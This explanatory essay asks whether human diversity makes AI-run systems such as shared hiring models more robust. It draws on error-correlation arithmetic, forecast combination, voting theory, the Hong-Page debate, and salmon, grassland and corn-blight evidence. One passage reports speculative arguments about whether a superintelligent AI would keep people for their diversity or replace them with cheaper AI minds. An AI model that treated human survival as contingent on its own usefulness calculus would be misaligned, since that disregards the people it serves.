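# Whether preserved human diversity makes AI-run systems more robust

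## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) models now screen job applicants, score borrowers and answer customers, work that large numbers of people used to do separately. Some researchers and commentators argue that these systems will break down less often, and less completely, if varied people still supply the data from which models learn or make some of the decisions. Similar reasoning applies in farming and finance. A farmer who plants one crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease, and an investor who holds many assets rarely sees all of them fall on the same day. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn that the crop comparison by itself proves little about algorithms.

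For example, suppose a thousand employers screen applications with the same model, which wrongly treats a gap in employment as a sign of poor work. An applicant who spent two years nursing a parent gets the same low score from every employer, so applying more widely does not help. A thousand hiring managers would also make mistakes, perhaps more of them, but some would not care about the gap, others would ask about it, and the applicant would probably get through somewhere.

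This contrast is somewhat overstated. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues point out that managers often agreed with one another before companies used algorithms, partly because companies want similar people and partly because managers share prejudices. But the prejudice varied between firms. They cite work by Patrick Kline and colleagues in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant who met bias at one firm could reasonably hope for less at the next. The case for human variety requires only that people's mistakes overlap less than those of the models that replace them.

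### Models, data and failure

An AI-run system is a set of linked decisions or services in which AI models make most of the choices. Applicant screening by those thousand employers counts as one, even though no single company runs it.

The models in such a system are built by machine learning, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) defines as learning from data without being explicitly programmed for each task. A language model is a machine-learning model that works with text. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes how it is trained. The model predicts missing or following words in billions of texts that people wrote. When a prediction resembles the actual text, the training procedure strengthens the network connections that produced it; otherwise, it weakens them. Over many repetitions, the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable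 numbers, come to encode regularities of human language and knowledge. Developers then train the model further on human feedback, which pushes it towards answers that people approve of.

Human variety can enter a model through the people who wrote its training text and the people whose feedback shaped its answers, long before the model decides anything. Human data means text, images, labels or choices that people, rather than a model, produced. Synthetic data is training data that a model generated.

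Robustness is the ability of a system to keep working when conditions change or a part fails. It is easy to confuse with average accuracy, which is the share of cases a system gets right. Two systems can be equally accurate and still fail in very different ways. Suppose 1,000 suitable applicants each apply to three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. That makes 300 wrongful rejections among 3,000 applications, so accuracy is 90% whether the employers screen independently or share one model. If they err independently, the rejections fall on about 271 different people, and only one applicant in the thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) is rejected by all three. If they share one model, the same 100 people are rejected by all three.

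The shared model adds correlated failure, which means that several parts of the system fail on the same case more often than they would if their failures were independent. For any two judges, error correlation measures this from 0, when their errors are unrelated, to 1, when they err on exactly the same cases. For larger groups, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) proposed dividing the observed rate at which people fail with every decision-maker by the rate expected under independence, which is the product of the separate failure rates. Independent employers score 1. The shared model in the example scores 100, because 10% of applicants fail with every employer, compared with the 0.1% expected under independence. The researchers divide by the expected rate so that high accuracy does not mask correlated failure, since a very accurate system's few errors may all fall on the same few people.

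Systemic rejection occurs when every decision-maker a person applies to turns them down. It is not always a mistake. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wants to practise law without having passed the bar exam should be turned down everywhere.

The usually suspected cause of correlated failure is algorithmic monoculture, which Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan defined in 2021 as many decision-makers relying on exactly the same algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues widened the term to cover similar algorithms, such as those trained on the same data. The wider sense is more useful because employers who buy from the same vendor may still get models that differ in detail.

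Variety protects a system only if its parts respond differently to the conditions that cause failure. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes this point from ecology. Other differences between the parts offer no safeguard. If a thousand managers of different ages, schooling and politics all reject any CV with a gap in it, an applicant who took time off to nurse a parent is no better off than with a model that does the same.

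### Three claims that often travel together

People who say that AI needs human diversity may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often used to support the others.

The most technical claim is that fresh human data keeps models from degrading. When developers repeatedly train models on model output, the models tend to lose quality and drop rare cases, a decline researchers call model collapse. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, report that mixing in original human text at each round lessens the decline. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, add a commercial worry that established companies may contaminate the common stock of data with AI-generated content, making it harder for newcomers to train models.

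A separate claim, which underlies the hiring example, is that varied human decision-makers keep errors from coinciding. Chin and colleagues apply it to civilisation as a whole. They argue that many peoples and institutions used to fail for unrelated reasons, so no single shock could bring them all down, and that handing decisions to a handful of similar models turns scattered human mistakes into the "shared mistakes of a few systems". They cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market in which businesses buy access to language models for their own software. That figure shows concentration but not correlated failure, since the three companies' models could still fail on different cases, and managers who all went to the same business schools could fail on the same ones. Chin and colleagues support the step from concentration to shared error with a theoretical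 paper and comparisons with ecosystems and banks, but the passage includes no direct comparison of human and machine mistakes.

The boldest claim is that advanced AI would have reason to preserve people because of the variety they provide. Grinnell College's *Humans, AI, and the Long Horizon* holds that such an AI would recognise human diversity and culture as worth maintaining and regard people as a resource. The online essay *AI Needs Us?* reaches a similar conclusion from a different premise. It argues that a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any person) that wanted to learn as much as possible would keep people because human society is too complex to simulate fully. In the discussion thread *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments*, a commenter who had interviewed the novelist Vernor Vinge recalls him describing the preservation of people as "a kind of backup system", since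 people would rebuild the machines if they all vanished.

These claims are independent. Fresh human text might keep a model's quality high, but a thousand employers who all used that model would still reject the same applicant. Independent decisions by managers improve the next model's training data only if somebody records those decisions and trains on them. The prediction about advanced AI could fail even if the two more modest claims are true of today's systems, because it needs three further premises. The AI must have goals that human variety serves, people must serve those goals better than anything the AI could build, and the advantage must be large enough to justify the resources needed to keep people.

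### What to ask of the evidence

A fair test of whether variety helps compares a varied group with a uniform one of similar quality. Replacing one good model with a dozen poor judges changes both quality and variety, so a bad result would be little evidence about variety. Hedden and Raghavan include this condition in their finding that a market with many different algorithms uses information better than a market with one, provided that the single algorithm is about as good as each of the many. The test also has to define failure, because an employer who fills every vacancy with a competent person may see nothing wrong with a screening system that rejects the same suitable applicant for every job.

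Many arguments skip the question of whether the variety has to be human. If several different models protect a system as well as several different people do, the evidence supports variety but doesn't show that people are needed. Firms could randomise some of their decisions, an option that the philosopher Kathleen Creel favours. Hedden and Raghavan show that one system combining many algorithms can match or beat the same algorithms working separately, although they doubt whether firms could build it in practice. Hodel and West found that variety among models protected against collapse more than their improvements to the training data did, including the addition of human text. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence, makes the strongest version of the argument.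 It argues that even if a superintelligence did profit from diverse advice, it could design a range of AI minds far more diverse than humanity and cheaper to run. No experiment supports this argument about what would be possible, but it correctly implies that anyone who wants to show that people are needed has to compare them with the best available substitute, not just with a single model.

The benefit of human diversity could shrink or grow as AI improves. As a model makes fewer errors, a person who overrules it has fewer chances to correct a mistake and more chances to spoil a correct answer. If Anyone Builds It cites chess, where a human and an AI together play better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone. But a more accurate model may also be used in more places, so each remaining error would have wider effects. Hodel and West found that enlarging their models and data sets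 worsened the collapse when one model did all the work, which made variety among models more valuable. A result from one generation of models therefore needs a date, and a trend across several generations is more informative than any single result.

The answers also depend on what kind of evidence supports them. Theory shows what could happen if certain assumptions hold. One example is Hedden and Raghavan's reply to the worry about applicants whom every employer rejects. If all firms rank candidates with one algorithm and hire in turn, each taking the best person still available, the runner-up at one firm gets the job at the next. With a fixed number of jobs, as many people end up without work as under a mixture of algorithms, though not necessarily the same people. If each firm instead hires everybody above a fixed score, the mixture leaves fewer people out, but only because the changed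 assumption adds jobs. The logic is sound in both cases, but it cannot establish which assumption fits a real labour market.

Experiments show what happens under conditions that the experimenter sets. In a 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues trained models on shared and on separate data and found that sharing data reliably made the models fail on the same individuals more often. When they instead built several systems on one foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to many tasks), the results were mixed and depended heavily on the method of adaptation. This gives reason to doubt that every shared component makes failures coincide. But such controlled conditions differ from ordinary use. Hodel and West ran their main tests on language models with about 125 million parameters, over ten rounds of retraining, because nobody could afford to repeat the exercise with commercial models,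 which are far larger.

Records of deployed systems show what has happened to real people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from 156 employers who all bought their screening from one vendor, the closest case to the thousand employers that anyone has yet examined at scale. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, more than chance would produce. In a separate study of 108 large US firms without a common vendor, rejections looked independent. The comparison suggests that sharing a vendor makes the same people more likely to be rejected everywhere, but nobody assigned employers to share a vendor or not, and the studies differ in other ways. The study of 108 firms sent invented applications for entry-level jobs and counted calls back from employers, while the vendor's records cover real applicants in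 many countries, for jobs up to director level, and count the model's recommendations. The vendor's records are also dated. They run from December 2018 to December 2022, and the models were not language models but scored how applicants played a set of online games.

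## Theory of when varied judgements reduce error

When several judges estimate the same quantity, such as how well an applicant would do a job, averaging their estimates offsets some of their errors, because one judge may be too generous where another is too harsh. If all the judges are too harsh about the same applicant, averaging does not help. The gain from averaging is therefore smaller when the judges' errors are more correlated.

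Suppose that no judge is consistently too high or too low, and that each judge's error has variance s². Variance here is the average squared error, and its square root, s, is the size of a typical error. The error of the average is the sum of n errors divided by n. Squaring the sum produces n terms in which an error multiplies itself, each worth s² on average, and n(n − 1) terms in which one judge's error multiplies another's, each worth r·s², where r is the error correlation between any two judges. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

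s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

If n judges' errors each have variance s² and every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of their average error is r·s² + (1 − r)s²/n. Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first. The group does as well as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges would, and this number is called the effective number of judges.

| Error correlation | Effective number, ten judges | Effective number, unlimited judges |
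|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A thousand judges whose errors correlate at 0.8 are therefore equivalent to fewer than 1.25 independent judges. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) reaches the same conclusion in a more general model, where a set of dependent sources gives only as much information as a smaller set of independent ones.

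The formula also shows how much individual accuracy a group can lose and still do as well, if its errors are less correlated. Suppose ten AI models each have an error size of 1 and their errors correlate at 0.8, so their average has a variance of 0.82. Ten people whose errors correlate at only 0.2 would match them if their individual errors were about 1.7 times as large, and would do worse if their errors were any larger. These correlations are invented, and later sections report measured ones. The formula applies to models and people alike, so ten models with a correlation of 0.2 would do as well as ten equally accurate people with the same correlation.

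### When a weaker judge still helps

Few employers choose between ten people and ten models. A more common question is whether to add a person to an AI that is already more accurate. Let the AI's error size be a, the human's h and their error correlation r. If the human's estimate gets weight w and the AI's gets 1 − w, the combined variance is

w²h² + (1 − w)²a² + 2w(1 − w)r·a·h

and the weight that makes it smallest is

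w = (a² − r·a·h)/(a² + h² − 2r·a·h)

J. M. Bates and Clive Granger derived this result for economic forecasts in 1969. The best weight on the human's judgement is positive only if r, the correlation between the human's errors and the AI's, is below a/h, the ratio of the AI's error size to the human's. If the AI's error size is 1 and the human's is 2, the limit is 0.5. A human whose errors correlate with the AI's at 0.3 then gets a weight of only about 0.11, which reduces the error variance by about 4%. If the human's error size is 4, the limit drops to 0.25, so a correlation of 0.3 is too high.

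Even that human has some use, since the formula gives them a weight of about −0.01, which cuts the variance by 0.3%. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, explain why a negative weight can make sense. When two forecasts usually err in the same direction and one errs by more, the gap between them indicates which way to correct the better one. They also find that small errors in the estimated correlation can change such weights a lot. Forecasters commonly set negative weights to zero, and an employer would lose almost no accuracy by ignoring this human.

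Poorly chosen weights can make the combined judgement worse than the AI's alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, a plain average of the AI with error size 1 and the human with error size 2 has a variance 55% higher than the AI alone. At that correlation, a plain average beats the AI alone only if the human's errors are less than about 1.5 times as large as the AI's.

As AI improves, the ratio of its error size to the human's (a/h) falls, and the correlation between their errors must be below this ratio for the human's judgement to get positive weight. If the human's error size is 2 and the correlation is 0.3, the human's judgement no longer gets positive weight once the AI's error size drops below 0.6. Beyond that point, it gets positive weight only if people also become more accurate or their errors become less correlated with the AI's.

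Whether the errors become less correlated depends on which mistakes the AI stops making. In the example with error sizes of 1 and 2, suppose that 60% of the AI's error variance comes from misleading CVs, which fool the human equally, and 40% from quirks of its own. If developers remove three quarters of the variance due to quirks, the correlation rises to 0.36 and the human's best weight drops from 0.11 to 0.03. If they halve the size of the AI's errors from misleading CVs, the correlation falls to 0.20 and the weight falls only to 0.06. Removing mainly the AI's quirks therefore leaves people little to correct, because they share most of the errors that remain.

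Giving people the same weight in every case may understate what they can add. Radchenko and colleagues also analyse weights that vary with information that predicts each forecaster's error. An employer who knew that the AI misjudged applicants with career gaps could rely on a manager for those applicants and on the AI for the rest, even if the manager deserved no weight on average.

All of this assumes that somebody knows the error sizes and the correlation. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a person deciding whether to use an AI of uncertain quality. If the person knew exactly how the AI's predictions related to the truth, any information in them that the person lacked would be useful. Without that knowledge, the person needs a rule that helps across the whole range of AI quality thought possible. Byun and Wilder prove that such a rule exists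 if the AI's predictions have some minimum relation to the truth and its errors are either unrelated to the person's or tend to go in the opposite direction. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, a guaranteed gain requires a better AI or a worse human, in proportion to the overlap. Byun and Wilder found this kind of overlap in the forecasting and social science data that they examined.

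### Majority votes

Groups usually answer yes-or-no questions by voting. The Marquis de Condorcet's theorem of 1785 shows that if voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. Three voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time, and eleven do so 92% of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse.

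Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who never confer may still rely on similar information or process it in similar ways. It allows for this with a correction from the 1980s in which voters follow an opinion leader to some degree. In a simple version, each of the others copies the leader in a fixed share of cases and judges independently in the rest. If all are 70% accurate and the share is 40%, three voters are right 73% of the time. A very large group is right only 70% of the time, no better than one person, because when the leader is wrong, only 42% of the others are right and the majority is wrong too. If the share falls modestly, to below about 29%, most of the others are right even when the leader is wrong, so a very large group is almost always right, as Condorcet concluded.

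Berger and colleagues apply the correction to a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately and a second person settles any disagreement, so the outcome is always the majority choice of the three. If both people are 70% accurate and all three err independently, the procedure beats the AI alone until the AI's accuracy reaches about 84%. If the two people's judgements correlate at 0.4, that limit falls to about 77%, because the second person more often repeats the first one's mistake. When people also agree closely with the AI, they find no combination of accuracies at which the procedure beats both the AI alone and a vote of three people.

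### Whether diversity can beat ability

In averaging and voting, each judge simply gives an answer, but in many tasks one person can build on another's attempt. For these tasks, Hong and Page (2004) argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a team drawn at random from a diverse pool outperforms a team of the best individuals. Page, in *Making the Difference*, attributes the gain to combining different problem-solving tools.

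Their theorem concerns a search for the best of a finite set of solutions. A solver starts at one solution and stops at another that is at least as good, and running the same solver again from there changes nothing. Team members work in relay, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can make further progress. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, that for every other solution at least one solver can move on from it, and that a single solver has the highest average score. From these conditions, Hong and Page concluded that with probability one there are team sizes at which the random team beats the team of top scorers.

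*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with four solutions worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The best solver improves 0.25 to 0.5 and 0.75 to 1 but cannot improve 0.5. One weaker solver can only improve 0.5 to 0.75, and another can only improve 0.25 to 0.5. Any number of copies of the best solver stay stuck at 0.5, while all three solvers together always reach 1.

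The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails if two solutions can have equal value, because solvers can then move between them without finding a better one. If ties are excluded, the assumptions already guarantee that the whole pool finds the best solution and that copies of one solver do not.

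The rest of the result follows from the team sizes, as Thompson shows by drawing solvers with a six-sided die. Fifty throws almost certainly produce at least one copy of each of the six solvers. Ten thousand throws produce well over fifty copies of the best solver, so the "best fifty" are all the same one. The random fifty do better because they include the best solver and all the others. An employer cannot hire fifty people from six applicants, so Thompson concludes that the theorem has no bearing on recruitment. Romaniega agrees that the result is trivial. In the four-solution example, the two weaker solvers together average 0.81 on the theorem's measure, average score, against 0.75 for the best solver, so Romaniega is wrong to add that a team without the best solver could not outperform that solver.

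The theorem assumes that copies add nothing, which is odd for people, who can divide up the work. Romaniega illustrates this with the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Under the assumption, a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would be no more use on it than one. The assumption can also mislead for software, though it looks more natural there. A thousand copies of one model, each searching a different part of a problem, could find a solution that a single copy would miss, but the theorem excludes this benefit.

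Hong and Page's defenders rely more on the computer simulation than on the theorem. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). They arranged 2,000 possible solutions in a ring and gave each a random value from 1 to 100. Each solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12 and moved whenever a step led to a higher value. Over 1,000 rings, nine random solvers working in relay reached an average value of 94.82, while the nine best individuals reached 92.53. The random team won 97.6% of the time.

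Thompson attributes such results to randomness, because teams chosen for maximum diversity did worse than a typical random team. But that test used Hong and Page's measure of diversity, which counted two solvers as different if they listed the same three steps in a different order. Grim and colleagues instead chose teams, without randomness, to cover as many step lengths as possible, and these teams clearly beat random ones. The top individuals did poorly together because they were so alike. On one ring, all nine used steps of 4 and 12.

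This answers Thompson on the cause, but it does not establish the general claim about experts. When every value is random, a solver that excels on one ring has no advantage on the next, so the "best" solvers are just lucky. Grim and colleagues therefore smoothed the values, making neighbouring solutions more alike, so that some solvers could do well across problems. Beyond a moderate degree of smoothness, the best individuals narrowly beat random teams, but random teams regained the lead when the range of available step lengths grew to about three times the smoothing factor. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found a further reason for caution. In nearly half of the runs with Hong and Page's settings, the random team had all twelve step lengths and could try every available move, which left expertise little to contribute.

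The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson concludes only that choosing the best individuals does not by definition produce the best team. For AI-run systems, the simulations support adding a solver that uses a method the others lack. That solver may be a person, but it may also be a model built in a different way.

The relay also assumes that cooperation takes no effort. Solvers agree on what counts as a better solution, recognise one when they find it and lose nothing by passing it on. Members of real groups have to explain their ideas and settle disputes. *The more the merrier?*, a study of groups solving complex problems, concludes that large groups may be a poor choice where a right answer is hard to demonstrate, and notes that coordination gets harder as groups grow. Empirical findings conflict even on whether diversity helps or hurts, according to *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity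 in collective learning*. The kind of task may explain part of this conflict. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites evidence that diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate quantities, and that ability tends to matter more in difficult technical problems.

### Rare failures that everyone shares

A group of judges can have a low average error and still fail completely on a few cases, and the correlation between pairs of judges does not show how often this happens. Suppose ten screening models each wrongly reject 5% of suitable applicants. That 5% includes the 1% who have an unusual career gap, whom all ten reject, and the models' other mistakes are independent. The error correlation between any two models is then only about 0.19, so by the formula for averages the ten are equivalent to 3.7 independent judges. Yet all ten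 reject one suitable applicant in a hundred. If applicants instead varied gradually in how hard they were to judge, all ten could wrongly reject only about one in 10,000, with the same error rate and the same correlation.

A majority vote among the ten models would cut wrongful rejections from 5% to about 1%, but nearly all the remaining mistakes would be unanimous, so no disagreement would alert anyone to them. Averaging doesn't remove shared errors either. If every judge marks a group of applicants down by the same amount, the group's average score falls by that amount, however many judges there are. Averaging can even make shared biases worse. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) asked language models to judge whether headlines about men and women, or about other social groups, were genuine or altered, and found that simple averages of several models' answers could exaggerate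 the biases the models shared.

One person without the blind spot could catch the failure, but only if the system gives that person enough influence. In a majority vote, ten models outvote one manager. A rule that sends every disputed case for review would let the manager's objection count, but it would also produce more false alarms. If ten judges each independently object to 5% of cases by mistake, at least one will object by mistake in about 40% of cases.

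Job applicants have an advantage over a voting panel because they need only one acceptance. Variety among employers protects suitable applicants from being rejected everywhere, but it also gives unsuitable applicants more chances of being accepted by mistake.

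## Field evidence from fisheries, grasslands and crops

The arithmetic of averaging judgements also applies to fish and plants. The total number of salmon across many rivers, or the total plant growth in a mixed meadow, usually varies less from year to year than its parts do, because the parts do not all rise and fall together. Ecologists call this the portfolio effect, a term from finance. They have measured it for decades in whole river systems and planted plots, and have recorded what happens when it weakens.

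### How splitting a total can steady it

Suppose a meadow produces an amount M of hay in an average year, and n plant species each supply an equal share, M/n. A population's variance over time tends to grow as its mean raised to some power z, so each species has variance a(M/n)^z, where a is a constant. If the species fluctuate independently, their variances add up to

n × a(M/n)^z = aM^z × n^(1−z)

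If a single species supplied all the hay, the yield would have variance aM^z. Splitting the same total equally among n species multiplies the variance by n^(1−z), which is below 1 only if z is above 1. If every pair of species has correlation r, the variance is also multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r.

| Exponent z | Variance with 16 independent species (one species = 1) | Variance with 16 species correlated at 0.2 |
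|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

When z is 2, the result is the same as for averaging 16 judges. When z is lower, small populations fluctuate more, relative to their size, than large ones, which offsets some or all of the benefit. When z is 1.5, a correlation of 0.2 is enough to cancel the benefit.

Doak, Bigger and colleagues (1998), in *The statistical inevitability of stability-diversity relationships in community ecology*, argued that adding species essentially always steadies totals such as a meadow's plant growth, even if the species hardly interact. They fitted a simulation to a grassland that the ecologist David Tilman had studied and concluded that averaging alone might explain much of its stability. Tilman, Clarence Lehman and Charles Bristow replied that year that the effect is not inevitable because it depends on z. Thibaut, Connolly and He (2012),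 in *Understanding diversity–stability relationships*, report that most theoretical work assumed z was between 1 and 2, but that a growing number of studies find higher values. They add that two decades of experiments had overwhelmingly found portfolio effects, though their size varied widely, and that the reverse also occurs in nature.

Almost any collection of parts that do not rise and fall exactly together will be somewhat steadier as a whole than its average part, so finding this effect in a river or a meadow proves little. It is more informative to measure how large the effect is compared with what fully independent parts would produce, and to find what makes it shrink.

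### Salmon that stopped varying separately

Several hundred populations of sockeye salmon breed in the rivers and lakes that drain into Bristol Bay, Alaska, and each fish returns to the water where it hatched. In 2010 Daniel Schindler and colleagues published an analysis of five decades of data on the numbers, ages and timing of these returns. According to Scientific American's *Taking Stock in Diversity*, some young fish spend one year in fresh water and others two, and the adults differ in how long they stay at sea and when they come back. Because of these differences, conditions that harm one population in a given year may suit another.

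Carlson and Satterthwaite report in *Weakened portfolio effect in a collapsed salmon population complex* that total returns to the bay were 41–77% more stable than returns to individual stocks, measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Schindler's team also predicted that without this diversity, poor returns would close the fishery every two or three years instead of once every 25. That comparison rests on a calculation, since nobody has tested it by making the bay's salmon uniform.

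Something similar happened in California's Central Valley. Dams cut Chinook salmon off from many of their breeding grounds, and five hatcheries now partly make up for the loss. Hatcheries exchanged fish and eggs, hatchery fish strayed into other rivers, and the autumn-run populations are now genetically indistinguishable. Carlson and Satterthwaite examined returns to nine rivers from 1957 to 2008. In the Sacramento basin, pooling five rivers reduced the coefficient of variation by 46% in the first 25 years but by only 28% in the last 25. Over the same time, the average correlation between rivers rose from 0.23 to 0.39. For five equally large and equally variable rivers, that rise alone would cut the reduction from 38% to 28%, so it plausibly accounts for much of the change.

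The valley also shows that a part can vary independently and still be too small to add much stability. Returns to the San Joaquin basin have little correlation with returns to the Sacramento, but the San Joaquin has only about a tenth as many fish, so including it made the valley's total just 2% more stable than the Sacramento's alone.

Chinook salmon in the Snake River, further north, changed in a similar way. *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon* (Moore, McClure and colleagues, 2010) found that more than 90% of the river's populations became more synchronised with one another over 40 years, while Bristol Bay's populations showed no such trend. Hatchery production and the number of large dams in the Snake River basin grew over the same period. The timing suggests that hatcheries or dams may have contributed, but their effects can't be separated from each other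 or from those of other changes in the basin. *Performance of salmon fishery portfolios across western North America* (Griffiths, Schindler and colleagues) attributed 87% of the variance in the Snake River total in 1985–2005 to populations rising and falling together.

Variety may not fully explain why Alaska does better. Griffiths and colleagues found that Alaskan Chinook returns were about 2.5 times as reliable as those in the rest of the western United States, but the individual Alaskan rivers were also steadier. Undamaged rivers may produce steadier runs whether or not they differ from their neighbours.

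### Grasslands planted to test the effect

Rivers differ in many ways besides variety, so ecologists also plant plots in which they set the number of species. At Cedar Creek in Minnesota, researchers marked out 168 plots of 9 by 9 metres in 1994. *Consumers Modulate Effects of Plant Diversity on Community Stability* reports that they gave each plot 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species, drawn at random from a pool of 18, and have weeded the plots every year to keep out other species. Random assignment of mixtures to plots makes it unlikely that differences in soil or shade explain the results.

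*Biodiversity stabilizes plant communities through statistical-averaging effects rather than compensatory dynamics* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) analysed 125 plots from this experiment from 2001 to 2018. Total plant growth was steadier in plots with more species, even though the individual species fluctuated more. More species can steady the total because their independent ups and downs average out, or because one species tends to grow when another shrinks. Averaging explained nearly all of the benefit of having more species, as it did across nine natural grasslands. In BioCON, a second Cedar Creek experiment with 59 plots, extra species did not make total growth steadier.

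Zhao and colleagues suggest that small plots may favour this result. A small plot holds few plants of each species, so much of the variation comes from chance births and deaths, which affect each species separately. Across a whole landscape, weather that affects every species at once would matter more, as would differences in how species cope with it.

*Biodiversity–stability relationships strengthen over time in a long-term grassland experiment* (Wagg, Roscher and colleagues, 2022) describes a 17-year experiment at Jena in Germany. The stabilising effect of extra species grew over roughly the first decade and then levelled off. The researchers measured stability as average growth divided by its standard deviation, but the improvement came from the average. Single-species plots became less productive over the years, while mixed plots maintained their productivity better. The effect of extra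 species on the standard deviation showed no consistent trend.

The broadest recent synthesis, a 2021 meta-analysis titled *Consistently positive effect of species diversity on ecosystem, but not population*, concludes that ecosystems with more species are generally steadier over time. The individual species within them are not consistently steadier, and the direction of the effect differs between land and water. *Cross‐Taxa Analysis of Long‐Term Data Reveals a Positive Biodiversity‐Stability Relationship* combines long-term records from hundreds of sites in Finland and also finds a generally positive link outside experiments, although the mechanism varies between groups of organisms.

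### The corn blight of 1970

Southern corn leaf blight was a minor disease in the United States until seed companies changed how they produced hybrid corn seed. Hybrid seed comes from crossing two parent lines, and the plants that bear it must not pollinate themselves. Workers used to prevent this by pulling off the pollen-bearing tassels by hand. From the early 1960s, companies avoided most of that labour by using plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which stops them from producing working pollen. Cytoplasm is the material in a cell outside the nucleus, and plants inherit it from the seed parent. Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85–90% of the corn grown in 1970 had the Texas type.

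There had been warnings. University of Wisconsin's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) describes an experiment in which two plant scientists grew pairs of inbred lines that differed genetically only in their cytoplasm. The lines with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible to yellow leaf blight, a different disease, and the others were resistant. According to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*, the Illinois scientist Art Hooker pointed out in the spring of 1970 that American hybrids came from many inbred lines but had essentially uniform cytoplasm.

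By then a new strain of the southern blight fungus, race T, was spreading through Florida and neighbouring states. Moist winds carried its spores north, and by late August it had reached Minnesota and Ontario. In July, forecasters had expected 83.1 bushels an acre, but farmers harvested an estimated 71.7. Bauer puts the national shortfall, including drought damage, at about 700 million bushels, roughly 15% of the forecast 4.8 billion. AgWeb reports a much higher estimate, a quarter of the crop. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, gives the cost as $1 billion at the time.

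The crop recovered within a year, with record yields in 1971. Growers in the worst-hit states had planted more resistant seed, but Bauer considers the weather more important. A warm, dry spring allowed early planting, and a cool, dry summer held the fungus back. More than half of the Corn Belt's acreage still had slight or mild infection. The record harvest is therefore poor evidence of how much the return to variety helped. Seed companies made a more lasting change in 1971, when they stopped using Texas cytoplasm and went back to removing tassels.

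Bruns treats the epidemic as a warning never to make crops so uniform again. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) disagrees that breeders made a grievous error and describes the epidemic as an unusual and unlucky result of a useful advance. Both attribute it to a widely shared trait and a new strain that exploited that trait. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* describes an oat epidemic that also followed breeders' introduction of a single gene. A few famous epidemics do not show how often uniformity leads to disaster, because uniform crops that never failed are harder to remember.

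### Different reactions to the same shock

The 1970 crop contained plenty of genetic variety, but hardly any in the trait that the fungus attacked. It lacked what ecologists call response diversity, meaning differences in how species that do the same job react to the same disturbance. Thomas Elmqvist and colleagues brought the term into wide use in 2003. It refines Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau's 1999 insurance hypothesis, which holds that an ecosystem with many species is more likely to include some that keep working when conditions turn against the rest. For example, two grasses may insure against drought better than ten that all wilt, if one of the two has deep roots.

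*The portfolio effect in a small-scale fishery* describes a fishery in an estuary where the saltiness of the water keeps changing. Catches stayed fairly steady because the fish species tolerated different levels of salt, so some did well when others did badly. But the most important species in the catch tolerated a wide range of salt levels by itself, so some of the stability usually credited to variety may have come from that one species.

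Pitzer, Zieschank and colleagues (2026), in *Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities*, tested the idea by transplanting grassland communities to sites with higher or lower land-use intensity. Communities whose species varied more in their responses functioned more steadily, but their mix of species changed more, so steadier functioning did not protect every species.

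Communities with more species can even fare worse under stress. *Quantifying the net effect of biodiversity on ecological stability* cites experiments in which more species made plant communities less resistant to drought, and made microbial communities steadier over time but less resistant to warming. One possible reason is that fast-growing species tend to be less hardy. In *Revisiting the classical biodiversity–ecosystem functioning and stability relationships in microbial microcosms*, researchers grew communities of 1 to 16 microbial species. Diversity steadied productivity under normal conditions but not under starvation or salt stress, and starving communities with more species died faster. Evidence that variety smooths ordinary fluctuations is therefore weak evidence that it will help in a crisis.

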